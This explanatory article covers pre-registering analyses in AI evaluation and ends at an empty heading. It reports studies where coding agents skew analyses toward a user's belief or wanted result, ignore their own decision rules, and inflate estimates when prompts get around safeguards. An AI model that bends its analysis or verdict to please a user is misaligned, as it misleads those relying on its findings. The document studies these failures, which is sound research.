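# Pre-specifying statistical tests in the evaluation of AI systems

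## How choosing the analysis after seeing the data misleads

Pre-specification means deciding, before anyone has seen a study's results, which data to use, how to turn them into a number, and what number will count in favour of the claim. Clinical trials have worked under registered plans for decades, and psychology began to adopt them in the 2010s. The practice is newer in AI evaluation, which measures what a model can do or how safely it behaves. Pre-specification matters there because there is usually more than one reasonable way to analyse evaluation data, and the results can differ by a lot.

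GSM8K is a benchmark of school-level arithmetic word problems. The software commonly used to run it has two rules for finding the final answer in a model's text, one strict and one flexible. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, had an accuracy of 0.232 under the strict rule and 0.566 under the flexible one, on exactly the same output. The strict rule expects a bare number after a row of hash signs. The model tended to write "$18" instead of "18", so the rule rejected 617 of 1,000 responses, 336 of which contained the right answer.

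Singh then ran a planned check on 200 of the problems. The score was 0.575 under the flexible rule and 0.120 under the strict rule, and all 91 answers that the rules marked differently were right under the flexible rule and wrong under the strict one. Turning off the chat template, the markup that presents a question to the model as a turn in a conversation, also lowered the GSM8K score from 0.575 to 0.475. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the same change raised the score from 0.415 to 0.460. Researchers therefore can't correct for this setting by assuming that it always moves scores in the same direction.

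The result comes from one small model, and Singh labels the check exploratory. A stronger model might well have less trouble with the dollar sign. But both scoring rules are reasonable. The flexible rule measures whether the model gets the sum right, and the strict rule also requires the answer to be in the expected form. An evaluator who has seen both scores can pick either and credibly defend the choice.

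### The statistical terms

Those two readings of "accuracy on GSM8K" are different estimands. An estimand is the quantity an evaluation is meant to estimate. An estimator is a rule for calculating an estimate of that quantity from the data, and one estimand can have several estimators. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency, plots two estimators for the first quantity and three for the second in its overview of their report.

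Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right or both are wrong on 850 of them. Only model A is right on 90 of the other 150, and only model B is right on the remaining 60, so A leads by 30 questions, or 3 percentage points. A may be better, or it may just have been lucky with these questions.

The null hypothesis is the claim under test, usually that there is no difference. If it is true here, each of the 150 disagreements was equally likely to favor A or B, like a toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation hold. In 150 tosses, a fair coin splits at least as unevenly as 90 to 60, in either direction, about 1.8% of the time, so p is about 0.018. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. When the null hypothesis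 is true, a single test with that cut-off still gives a significant result 5% of the time, and such a result is called a false positive.

A confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The 95% interval in the example runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points. The "95%" means that over many valid uses of the method, 95% of the intervals contain the true value. Power is the probability that a test gives a positive result when that result is correct. If A is truly 3 points better and the models disagree on 15% of questions, a test on 1,000 questions will detect the difference about 69% of the time, and a test on 300 questions will detect it about 27% of the time.

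A test on 300 questions will usually miss a real gap of 3 points, so a null result (a finding of no difference) from such a test does not establish that the gap is absent.

People often misread p-values. Even *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), an article about problems of this kind, explains the p-value as "the probability that a perceived result is actually the result of random variation". In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list nearly the same statement as an error, because a p-value is calculated by assuming that chance alone was at work and so cannot also be the probability that this assumption is true. A systematic review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced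 statistical training.

In the definition, "every other assumption" includes, according to Greenland and colleagues, the assumption that nobody used interim results to decide which analyses to present. If somebody did, the reported p-value no longer has the meaning the definition gives it. It can be small because the analyst selected it for being small, or, as they point out, large because the analyst selected it for being large.

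### The choices in an ordinary evaluation

The literature calls the decisions that open the door to this "researcher degrees of freedom"; the plainer name is analytic choices. In a comparison of two language models they come up in roughly this order:

1. Items: the full benchmark, a random subset, or whatever remains after someone removes questions that look faulty.
2. Prompts: the wording of the instruction, the number of worked examples, the chat template.
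3. Sampling: how random the model's output may be, how many answers to draw per question, how long the model may go on.
4. Judge: a strict or flexible matching rule, a human grader, or another language model with a grading prompt of its own.
5. Exclusions: whether a refusal or a garbled response counts as wrong, drops out of the data, or earns a second try.
6. Aggregation: an average over all questions or over subjects, and the mean of several runs or a majority vote among them.
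7. Estimator: the raw difference in accuracy, a ratio, or a difference adjusted by a regression for the difficulty of the questions.
8. Resampling unit: what the evaluator imagines drawing afresh when working out the uncertainty. It could be single questions, groups of questions that share a passage, or whole runs of the model, and the interval can come out much wider under one than under another.
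9. Test: paired or unpaired, one-sided or two-sided, and the cut-off.
10. Stopping point: a fixed number of questions, or whenever the result looks clear.

The first three of these ten choices affect the data and the rest affect what is done with it, but an evaluator who can rerun a model overnight can change any of them after seeing a result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty such choices for behavioural experiments on language models, including the tools an agent may use and the memory it keeps between trials.

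Some of these choices look minor but can change the result. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a study of language models as annotators for social science, models labeled the stance of texts on abortion. The open model Mistral put the share of texts against abortion at 37.1% with a prompt that stressed safety, and at 53.9% with one that asked it to reason step by step. Both figures were well below the 67.5% in the reference labels, and a researcher who used only one of the prompts would not have seen the 16.8-point gap between them.

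The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten choices with two options each make 1,024 analyses. Five choices with five options each make 3,125, as the textbook chapter *Preregistration* notes. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. The test crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 combinations. On the anchoring index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Across the combinations, the index ranged from below zero, where estimates move away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

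Not all of that spread is arbitrary. The nine models may really differ from one another, and anchoring may depend on the question. Only the outlier rule is a choice about the analysis in the narrow sense. The problem is that the researcher's conclusion is likely to be about "language models" in general. Vaccaro gives the example of a paper that reports human-like anchoring in three models from different families. Although this sounds like a robustness check, nine models contain 84 different sets of three, and a reader who sees one set can't tell how the researcher arrived at it.

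### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose there is no real effect, and an evaluator runs 20 independent tests with the usual cut-off of 0.05. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly staying quiet. All 20 stay quiet with probability 0.95^20, about 36%, so the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

An evaluator who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level and reports only the best result will find a statistically significant effect about two times in three, even when no real effect exists.

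Safety evaluations often give people the opposite wish. A developer would like to report that an update did not make a model more harmful, and for that purpose the welcome result is the one that is not significant. Suppose the harm is real and each of three independent tests has 80% power to detect it. All three detect it with probability 0.8^3, about 51%, so the chance that at least one misses is

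1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 0.49.

Researchers conventionally limit a test's false-positive rate to 5% but accept a 20% chance of missing a real effect. At those rates, a developer who wants to report "no significant effect" has about an even chance of getting that result within three tries, even when the effect is real. An evaluator looking for a false positive needs about 14 tries for the same odds. Many evaluations have less than 80% power, so they miss real effects even more often.

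| Independent analyses tried | At least one false positive, no real effect | At least one miss, real harm, 80% power | At least one miss, real harm, 50% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% | 88% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With low enough power the developer need not shop at all. The 300-question test in the earlier example misses a real 3-point gap 73% of the time at the first attempt. (An equivalence test, which asks whether the data show the difference to be small, puts the burden of proof the other way round.)

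These figures assume independent tests, but analyses of one dataset are not independent. They use the same questions and responses, so they share most of their random error. If the sample happens to favour model A, it will tend to do so under both the strict rule and the flexible rule, so a second analysis raises the chance of finding a difference by less than a second dataset would. In the extreme case where the analyses always agree, the rates stay at 5% and 20% however many the evaluator runs.

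Real cases lie in between. If the test statistics are jointly normal and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the 64% for 20 tests falls to about 42%, and the 49% for three tests falls to about 39%. At a correlation of 0.9, the figures are roughly 15% and 28%. Correlation thus greatly reduces the chance that a long search turns up a false positive. It reduces the risk from the developer's three tries less, because a single test already carries most of that risk.

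The arithmetic has a second flaw, which makes it understate the problem. It assumes that the analyses estimate the same quantity equally well and differ only by chance. But one of the two answer rules for GSM8K gave a far lower score than the other on the same text, and it would do so however many problems were tested. More data shrinks differences due to chance but not systematic ones, so in a large evaluation the convenient score comes with a very narrow confidence interval.

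### One analysis can be enough

The modern form of this argument comes from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used real participants and legitimate statistics to support an impossible claim, that listening to a song can make people younger. They had undergraduates listen to a song and then state their date of birth. Those who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard a control song (p = 0.040).

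Then they published the full account. The study had 34 participants and used three songs, one of which the first report had left out. They had asked about a dozen questions, including each participant's political orientation and the square root of 100. They had checked the result after about every ten participants, without deciding beforehand when to stop. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of each participant's father, and without that adjustment p was 0.33.

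Simulations show how much each kind of flexibility raises the false-positive rate. Testing two outcome measures correlated at 0.5, and then their average, gave a rate of 9.5%, compared with 14% for three unrelated tests. Adding ten observations per group when the first result was not significant gave 7.7%. Flexibility in using a control variable gave 11.7%, and the option to drop one of three conditions gave 12.6%. Combining all four gave 60.7%. In a separate simulation, a researcher who started with ten observations per group, tested after each new one, and stopped at significance or at 50 got a false positive 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop by looking at the results so far.

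The term "p-hacking" suggests a researcher who tries analyses until one works. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, regretted the term for that reason. They doubted that many researchers do this, and they worried that honest researchers, knowing they had run only one analysis, would conclude that the problem did not apply to them.

Gelman and Loken distinguish four procedures. Here y is the data, T is the test and φ is the full set of analytic choices. A researcher may have only one possible test, T(y). A researcher may have many possible tests and fix one in advance, T(y; φ). A researcher may run a single test but choose it based on the data, T(y; φ(y)). Or a researcher may deliberately search for a result by running many tests and reporting the best. Gelman and Loken think that most of the damage comes from the single test chosen based on the data, which feels to the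 researcher just like having planned the test.

Running only one test does not keep the false-positive rate at 5% if the evaluator chooses the test after seeing the data. Suppose an evaluator has two unrelated safety scores for each of two models that are in truth equally safe. The evaluator looks at the averages, sees that the gap is larger relative to its noise on the second score, thinks of a good reason why that score is more meaningful, and tests only that one. The false-positive rate is then 1 − 0.95^2, or 9.75%, the same as if the evaluator had run both tests and reported the smaller p-value, because the evaluator picked the score with the larger gap relative to noise, which is also the one with the smaller p-value.

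Choosing the analysis after seeing the data can mislead even when the reason for the choice is good. Suppose an evaluator finds that the automatic judge mishandles answers in one language and drops that language. This may well be right, but if those answers had favoured the conclusion the evaluator wanted, he or she might not have looked for a fault in the judge or chosen the same remedy.

Gelman and Loken acknowledge that it is odd to fault a study for what the researchers would have done with data they never had, but they point out that a p-value is itself a statement about data that might have turned up. *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (Gelman, 2016) uses this point to criticize the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values, which asked researchers to disclose how many analyses they had run, and which ones. For the evaluator with two safety scores,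 a complete disclosure would list only one analysis and would still mislead, because it would omit what the evaluator would have done with different data.

Gelman and Loken also say that this problem is less of a concern when real differences are large, samples are large and measurements are precise. Some AI evaluations meet these conditions. If one model scores 90% and another scores 40%, the choice of statistical test does not explain the gap. The risk is greater when comparing close rivals, two versions of one model, or a model before and after a safety measure, and many of the claims people want to make about AI systems involve such comparisons.

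*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) describes more than forty practices that fall short of fraud but can undermine a reported result, most of them in the testing of language models on public benchmarks. Some are new forms of familiar practices, such as choosing the prompt, random seed or benchmark subset that shows a model at its best. Others have no close counterpart in psychology. For example, developers can tune their own system carefully but put little effort into setting up a rival for comparison. Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, which spoils the result before any analysis begins and which no statistical plan would catch.

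The biggest change since the Beatles study is how easy it has become to try again. Simmons and colleagues had to recruit 34 undergraduates. As Vaccaro points out, another configuration of a language-model experiment takes seconds to run, costs pennies and leaves no trace in the published paper, and AI agents can now do the analysis too, so it need not take up the researcher's time.

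## What happens when AI agents choose the analysis

A coding agent is a language model that can write and run code, read the output and decide what to do next. Given a dataset and a question, it can clean the data, fit the statistical models and write the report without help. In a survey of 1,260 social scientists, 20% had adopted such agents by early 2026, and 81% had at least tried chatbots in their research (Anthropic, *Coding agents in the social sciences*, 2026).

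An AI agent faces the same analytic choices as a person. It might be more neutral because it has no career to advance, but developers also train language models to please their users, who may have a result in mind. Several experiments in 2026 tested agents' neutrality by keeping the data and the question fixed and changing only what the prompt said about the expected or desired answer. Most used social-science or health data, not AI evaluations.

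### Opposite beliefs, same data

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents four disputed questions: whether immigration makes people more or less willing to support the welfare state, whether coffee is good or bad for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria influences body-mass index. For each question they wrote two personas, short paragraphs that gave the agent a belief about the answer. The two personas disagreed about the direction of the effect for immigration and coffee, and about whether there was an effect for social media and gut bacteria. The researchers asked every agent for a rigorous analysis and none for a particular result. They assigned 20 agents to each persona, 160 in all, using Anthropic's Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model.

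Each agent worked through ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, recorded the results, and planned the next ten with all the earlier results in view. After the last round it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding.

The agents' results on the immigration question can be compared with people's, because 73 research teams had already analysed the same international survey data. Miao and colleagues used the 42 teams with a clear stance. The two human camps' effect estimates differed by 0.028 on average, which means they were 2.8 points apart on how much support for welfare changed with each percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. The estimates of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap.

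The statistical significance of the results differed far more between the agents than between the people. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 or below about -2 counts as significant. The average gap in Z was 0.6 between the human camps and 5.7 between the agents.

To check whether each side had found a different part of a complicated truth, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years. This broke any systematic link with welfare attitudes, so there was no real effect to find. Agents with opposing beliefs still ended up 0.008 apart. That is two-fifths of the gap on the real data, and it can only have come from the choice of analysis.

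### How the gap grew

In the agents' logs, the two sides' average results were nearly identical on all four questions in the first round. The averages then moved apart round by round through the tenth, and the final pick widened the gap again. Miao and colleagues call the first effect exploration and the second selection. Both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

Two agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same result from a simple regression, a small negative effect of immigration on support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence for its belief. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimate, and planned to add terms to control for them. Many statisticians would have advised the same, but if the estimate had been positive, the agent might not have looked for a distortion. Gelman and Loken worried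 about this kind of data-dependent choice, which here was repeated over ten rounds.

The choice of immigration measure mattered most. The dataset contains both the stock of migrants (the share of residents born abroad) and the flow (how many people are moving). Models that used the stock tended strongly towards negative estimates of the effect, while models that used the flow tended towards positive ones. The odds that a model used a flow measure were 2.2 times as high for the pro-immigration agents as for the anti-immigration agents.

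Miao and colleagues tried to remedy this by fixing the measure in advance for the immigration question. They required every agent to report the effect of migrant stock on a combined score of support for welfare, but the gap between the two beliefs remained. In the terms of the previous section, this fixed the estimand but left the estimator open, so agents could still choose the type of model, the countries, the survey years and the control variables. Miao and colleagues plot the remaining gap but do not give a number for it, so it is hard to say how much the restriction helped.

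### What a reviewer of the final report can catch

Most of the reports looked sound. A separate agent, OpenAI's Codex, read a structured summary of each reported analysis and judged whether the analysis had an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the results above include only those. The pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

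These pass rates are less reassuring than they look. Another agent had repaired faults in the statistical inference before the AI review began. The human reviewers often disagreed, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers were also told not to fail an analysis merely because they would have chosen a different one, so a pass means that a competent researcher could defend the analysis. Two analyses with opposite conclusions can both pass, and a reviewer who sees only the reported model can't tell that the agent picked it from 100 models.

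Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so anyone could run 20 agents for roughly $34 and publish the report that suited them best. This would add another round of selection to the agents' own. The agents' logs could also help expose this selection. Miao and colleagues use the logs to estimate how unusual a reported result is among all the defensible ones, a measure they call the m-value.

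### Experiments in which a belief changed little

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration data and got a different answer. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with a neutral prompt, then repeated the runs with an opening sentence that cast the agent as a social scientist who believes immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The belief changed which methods the agents used, but the average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. That change, if meaningful at all, is in the opposite direction from the stated belief.

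The agents' verdicts also changed little. The number of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code, and from 3 to 4 for Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute both changes to noise, which is reasonable, but 20 runs per group can't rule out a real change. If the true rate had risen from 10% to 25%, a standard test on two groups of 20 would miss the rise at least three times in four. The estimates are therefore better evidence than the verdicts that the belief had little effect.

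*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with a similar result. It collected 4,946 runs from four language models on three datasets: football referees and the skin tone of the players they send off, US election surveys, and a trial of AI coding tools. All agents were told in advance exactly which quantity to estimate, and an AI auditor removed a third of the runs as invalid. The results of the remaining runs still varied widely, and on the election surveys they differed even in the direction of the effect. Describing the hypothesis in the prompt as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

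Miao and colleagues also cite *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a February 2026 working paper by Samuel Asher and colleagues. According to Miao and colleagues, hints about the desired direction moved the agents' estimates only modestly, but the agents inflated their estimates when explicit prompts got around their safeguards.

The three experiments that tested a belief by itself differ in several ways at once:

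| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the prompt | A paragraph, plus a reminder in every round | One opening sentence | Hypothesis described as plausible or implausible |
| Groups compared | Opposite beliefs | One belief against none | Opposite expectations |
| Amount of searching | 100 models, required | Up to the agent, after it wrote a plan | Up to the agent, within an hour |
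| Main outcome | The one model the agent reported | Average of all its models, and its verdict | Verdict and p-value |
| Effect of the belief | Clear gap | None detected | Modest |

Miao and colleagues describe their personas as stating only a belief, but the pro-immigration prompt also includes the sentence "You approach empirical analysis from this perspective", and each of the ten rounds began with an instruction to the agent to recall its perspective. Comparing agents with opposite beliefs should also give about twice the gap of comparing agents with one belief to agents with none, if the two beliefs shift the results by equal amounts in opposite directions.

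The forced repetition probably matters most. In Miao and colleagues' data, the belief was in the prompt from the start, yet there was almost no gap in the first round. The gap appeared once the agents had seen results and had to produce ten more models each round. An agent that reads a belief once, writes a plan and mostly decides for itself when to stop has fewer chances to react to unwelcome results. That would explain why the three experiments disagree, but nobody has yet tested it by running the same agents with and without the reminders and compulsory rounds. The experiments also used different language models, which may account for part of the disagreement.

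The 72% figure is only as reliable as the human gap it refers to, and that gap is unsettled. As Bertran and colleagues note, the original studies of many human analysts found no strong link between researchers' prior beliefs and their results. The ideological gap in the immigration data comes from a later reanalysis, and its size depends on how the teams are sorted. Miao and colleagues sorted teams by whether they expected the hypothesis to be true, while Alizadeh and colleagues sorted them by their views on immigration policy. With the latter sorting, 28% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were significantly negative, compared with 25% for neutral teams.

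### Asking the agent for a result

The experiments' findings are more consistent when the prompt asks for a particular result. In a third set of runs, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fit the hypothesis. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Its estimates changed much less. The share that was significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, within the margin of error. Codex's supporting verdicts rose only from 3 to 5.

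So most of the change in Claude Code was in the conclusions it drew from its numbers. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to a lack of decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 written plans stated in advance what would count as support, for instance that at least four of six coefficients must be negative and significant. Under the prompt that asked for support, only 8 plans did.

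Their own counts suggest that this is not the main explanation. Of the 12 runs without a rule in the plan, 10 ended in a verdict of support, but so did all 8 runs with a rule. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule ended in support. Writing down a rule evidently did not protect the conclusion from the influence of the prompt. Only 2 of the 20 final reports quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt, so several agents seem to have written a rule and then ignored it. An agent told to find support can also choose an easy rule when it writes its own plan.

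Bertran and colleagues also found that agents tended to reach the answer the prompt requested. Two of their five prompts asked the agent to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and the stronger of the two openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was higher under that prompt than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 points on the coding trial.

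Their auditor also had more information than Miao and colleagues' reviewers, because it read the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs under the three prompts that did not ask for support, and 53% and 57% under the two that did. These rejections narrowed the difference in conclusions but did not remove it. The auditor may have succeeded partly because the searching was blatant, and an agent that has merely absorbed a belief leaves less obvious traces.

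None of these experiments can show whether an agent moved away from the truth, because nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, avoided this problem by simulating five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. The merger raised prices by 7% to 10% in three of six departments and had no effect in the others, so the average effect at the end was 4.17%. Prices rose gradually and at different times in different hospitals, which makes the effect easy to underestimate.

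Fourteen language models analysed these data and a relabelled copy about retail stores, producing 2,160 responses. A neutral prompt asked the model to determine the effect of the merger. A second prompt said that the user wanted to show that hospitals raise prices, and a third said that the user wanted to show that they do not. The third resembles the situation of the developer in the previous section, who hopes to report that an update did no harm. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models under the neutral prompt, but their estimates fell sharply towards zero under the third.

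Allen and Peterson conclude that accuracy and resistance to pressure can trade off. They suggest that a model that sees more ways to analyse the data also has more ways to produce the result the user wants. However, fourteen models is a small sample, and newer models tend to be better at both statistics and following instructions, so the pattern may only reflect better instruction-following. A request to "show" something is also more than a hint, since the user may want the best case for one side. Even so, a reader who sees only the resulting estimate could not tell that the model had argued for one side.

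### How far this carries over to AI evaluations

None of these experiments had an agent compare two AI models on a benchmark, so the size of the problem there is unknown. The closest case is the coding trial in Bertran and colleagues' study. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI tools and measured how long they took. Random assignment removes much of the need to adjust for background differences, and Bertran and colleagues had fixed the quantity to estimate as the ratio of typical times with and without AI, comparing tasks done by the same developer. Conclusions still swung more on this dataset than on the other two.

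Some of the choices analysts had with the immigration data don't exist in a benchmark comparison. When two models answer the same 1,000 questions, there are no countries to leave out and little reason to add control variables. But an agent that runs an AI evaluation can produce new data by changing the prompt or the sampling settings, while social scientists with a finished survey have to work with the answers they already have.

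Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such settings can matter in "silicon samples", where a language model answers survey questions in place of people. Cummins, rather than an agent, chose the settings, crossing nine models with different levels of randomness or reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail, and three ways of dividing the questions among prompts, which made 252 configurations. Each configuration simulated the same 85 people, who had answered questions about whether the world is just and about their gut feelings towards two racial groups.

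The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.26 among the real people but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated ones. That range is too wide to be due to chance alone. If the true correlation were near the average of 0.21, about 230 random samples of 85 respondents should all give correlations between about −0.1 and 0.5.

Small changes in settings could have large effects. One configuration of GPT-3.5 gave a correlation within 0.02 of the human figure of 0.26 when the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, was 1. The same configuration gave 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Configurations that did well on one criterion often did badly on another, so a researcher could not simply pick the best one. The human figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45, so a close match to it may be partly luck.

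Cummins then reanalysed part of a well-known 2023 paper that had presented silicon samples as a promising method. Across 66 configurations, the correlation between the simulated and human patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher could have used defensible settings to report either that the method works well or that it hardly works.

An agent running an AI evaluation could choose these settings as well as the statistical analysis. Miao and colleagues expect the same problem in AI evaluation, because conclusions about a model can change with the benchmark suite or the metric. If their result carries over, the risk is greatest when the agent sees the scores, can try again, and knows which model its user hopes will win.

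A small test by Bertran and colleagues suggests how to narrow that freedom. They gave AI analysts the documented analysis of one of the human teams that had studied the football referees, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The analysts' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, and the choices the team had left undocumented did not change the conclusion. Describing the whole analysis removed most of the wide disagreement that had remained when only the quantity to estimate was named, at least for this one dataset and this one team's specification.

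## Registering the analysis before the evaluation runs

In the football-referee test, AI analysts largely agreed once they had a complete description of one team's analysis. To preregister a study, researchers write such a description of their own analysis before they have any results, and store it where they can't change it. Readers can then check whether the published analysis matches the planned one.

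The medical registry ClinicalTrials.gov, launched in 2000, now holds more than half a million entries. Psychologists later began preregistering studies after a run of failed replications. In the best-known replication project, published in 2015, 97% of the original studies had significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered psychology studies report smaller effects and more null results than others. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the pattern could come from less selective reporting or from researchers choosing to preregister their riskier hypotheses.

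### What goes into the plan

Vaccaro proposes a registration template for experiments on AI agents, with fields for the models, prompts and settings that a form designed for human studies would leave out. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, fit similar details into the eight questions of AsPredicted, a registry with a deliberately short form. The table below draws on both for an invented case. A company has revised an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and it hopes the new version gives dangerous answers less often.

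| Field | Vague entry | Precise entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new version is safer | The new version gives dangerous answers to a smaller share of the 600 attached questions than the old version |
| Model versions | Our assistant, before and after the update | Builds 4.1.7 and 4.2.0, both run between 1 and 3 June |
| Prompts | A standard medical prompt | The full text of the system prompt and of every question, attached |
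| Settings | Default settings | Temperature 0, one answer per question, at most 1,000 tokens, no web search |
| Sample size | Several hundred questions | All 600 questions, with no look at the results before the end |
| Scoring | An AI judge will rate safety | A named judge model and version, with its grading prompt attached; a pharmacist decides where the judge gives no verdict |
| Exclusions | We will remove invalid responses | Refusals stay in and count as not dangerous. Garbled responses get one rerun, and if that fails too, the question drops out for both versions. If more than 5% of questions drop out, the comparison is void |
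| Estimator | Compare the rates of dangerous answers | The new version's share of dangerous answers minus the old version's, on the questions that remain |
| Test | An appropriate significance test | A two-sided exact test on the questions where only one version's answer is dangerous |
| Decision rule | We will conclude that the update helped if the results support it | Claim an improvement only if the new version's share is lower and p is below 0.05 |
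| Response to each outcome | (blank) | Significantly lower: release. Significantly higher: withhold. Neither: publish the interval, claim neither improvement nor equal safety, and register a larger test on new questions |

The vague entries all sound reasonable, but they let the company decide later what they mean. "Safer" could mean fewer dangerous answers, more warnings or more referrals to a doctor, and a company that can choose among three measures is more likely to find one that improved.

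The entry on exclusions can determine the result. Suppose the old version answers all 600 questions and 72 of its answers are dangerous, a rate of 12%. The new version refuses 120 questions and gives 54 dangerous answers to the rest. If refusals count as not dangerous, its rate is 54 out of 600, or 9%, a reduction of 3 percentage points. If refusals are excluded, its rate is 54 out of 480, or 11.25%, a reduction of only 0.75 points. Someone concerned about harm to patients may well prefer the first figure, while someone who wants to know whether the advice improved would prefer the second. An entry that reads only "We will remove invalid responses" permits either calculation, because it doesn't specify whether refusals are invalid.

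Vaccaro asks for the model's exact identifier, because a name like "GPT-4" covers several versions. Providers may also change a model's behavior without changing its name, so the plan should give the dates of access, and the researchers should keep complete logs of inputs and outputs. The plan should also include the prompts word for word.

The company should have a reason for its sample size. If the old version alone gives a dangerous answer on 7% of questions, and the new version alone on 3%, the registered test on 600 questions has about 85% power. Fixing the number also stops the company from adding questions until the difference becomes significant.

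The last row matters most when the result is not significant, because the company might then be tempted to announce that the update did no harm. Writing a rule down doesn't make anyone follow it, as Alizadeh and colleagues' agents showed, but if the rule is public, readers can at least notice when the company breaks it.

In Vaccaro's template, researchers also report how many versions of the prompt they tried while developing the plan, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts is fine, but readers need to know that the researchers may have chosen the one in the plan because it gave the expected answer.

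Researchers can still explore after registering an analysis, though some worry that registration would stifle this. Surprising model behaviour often turns up when nobody planned to look for it. Researchers must label such findings as exploratory, and they can register a second study to confirm them. The template also allows plans with branches. For example, a plan may say that if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%, the researchers will switch to harder questions from a backup set. The plan must specify both the condition and the response in advance.

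Vaccaro argues that people who build predictive models, who often test no hypothesis, can still use a registration form that asks for one. They can register the error measure, the division of the data into training and test sets, and the score that will count as success. This seems right for the final evaluation but is less convincing for building the model, where many choices sensibly depend on how the last attempt went.

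Even a precise plan covers only one prompt and one judge out of many possible ones. Researchers who want a broader conclusion can register a set of prompts and models, with a rule for combining the results, and then report every result.

### Proving when the plan was written

A registry such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework (OSF) keeps a dated copy of the plan that the researchers can't alter. Many AI researchers use a cryptographic hash instead. The usual function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A researcher can therefore publish the string, keep the file private, and later release the file to prove that it hasn't changed. This is useful when the plan contains test questions that shouldn't leak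 into a model's training data.

A hash proves what the file contained but not when somebody wrote it. If the researchers keep the hash only in their own repository, readers have to trust them about the date. Git, the version-control software most programmers use, records dates, but it takes them from the user's computer, and the owner of a repository can rewrite its history. Researchers can get an independent record of the date for free by sending the hash to a registry or posting it publicly.

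Self-held hashes also can't show how many plans the researchers wrote. A researcher could hash ten different plans, run them all, and release the file that matches the best result. Registries make this harder. According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF requires registrations to become public after an embargo. Neither a hash nor a registry can show that the researchers hadn't already seen the results. In Vaccaro's template, researchers attest that data collection hasn't begun, which makes lying riskier, but readers still have to take their word for it.

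### Plans that met an unwelcome result

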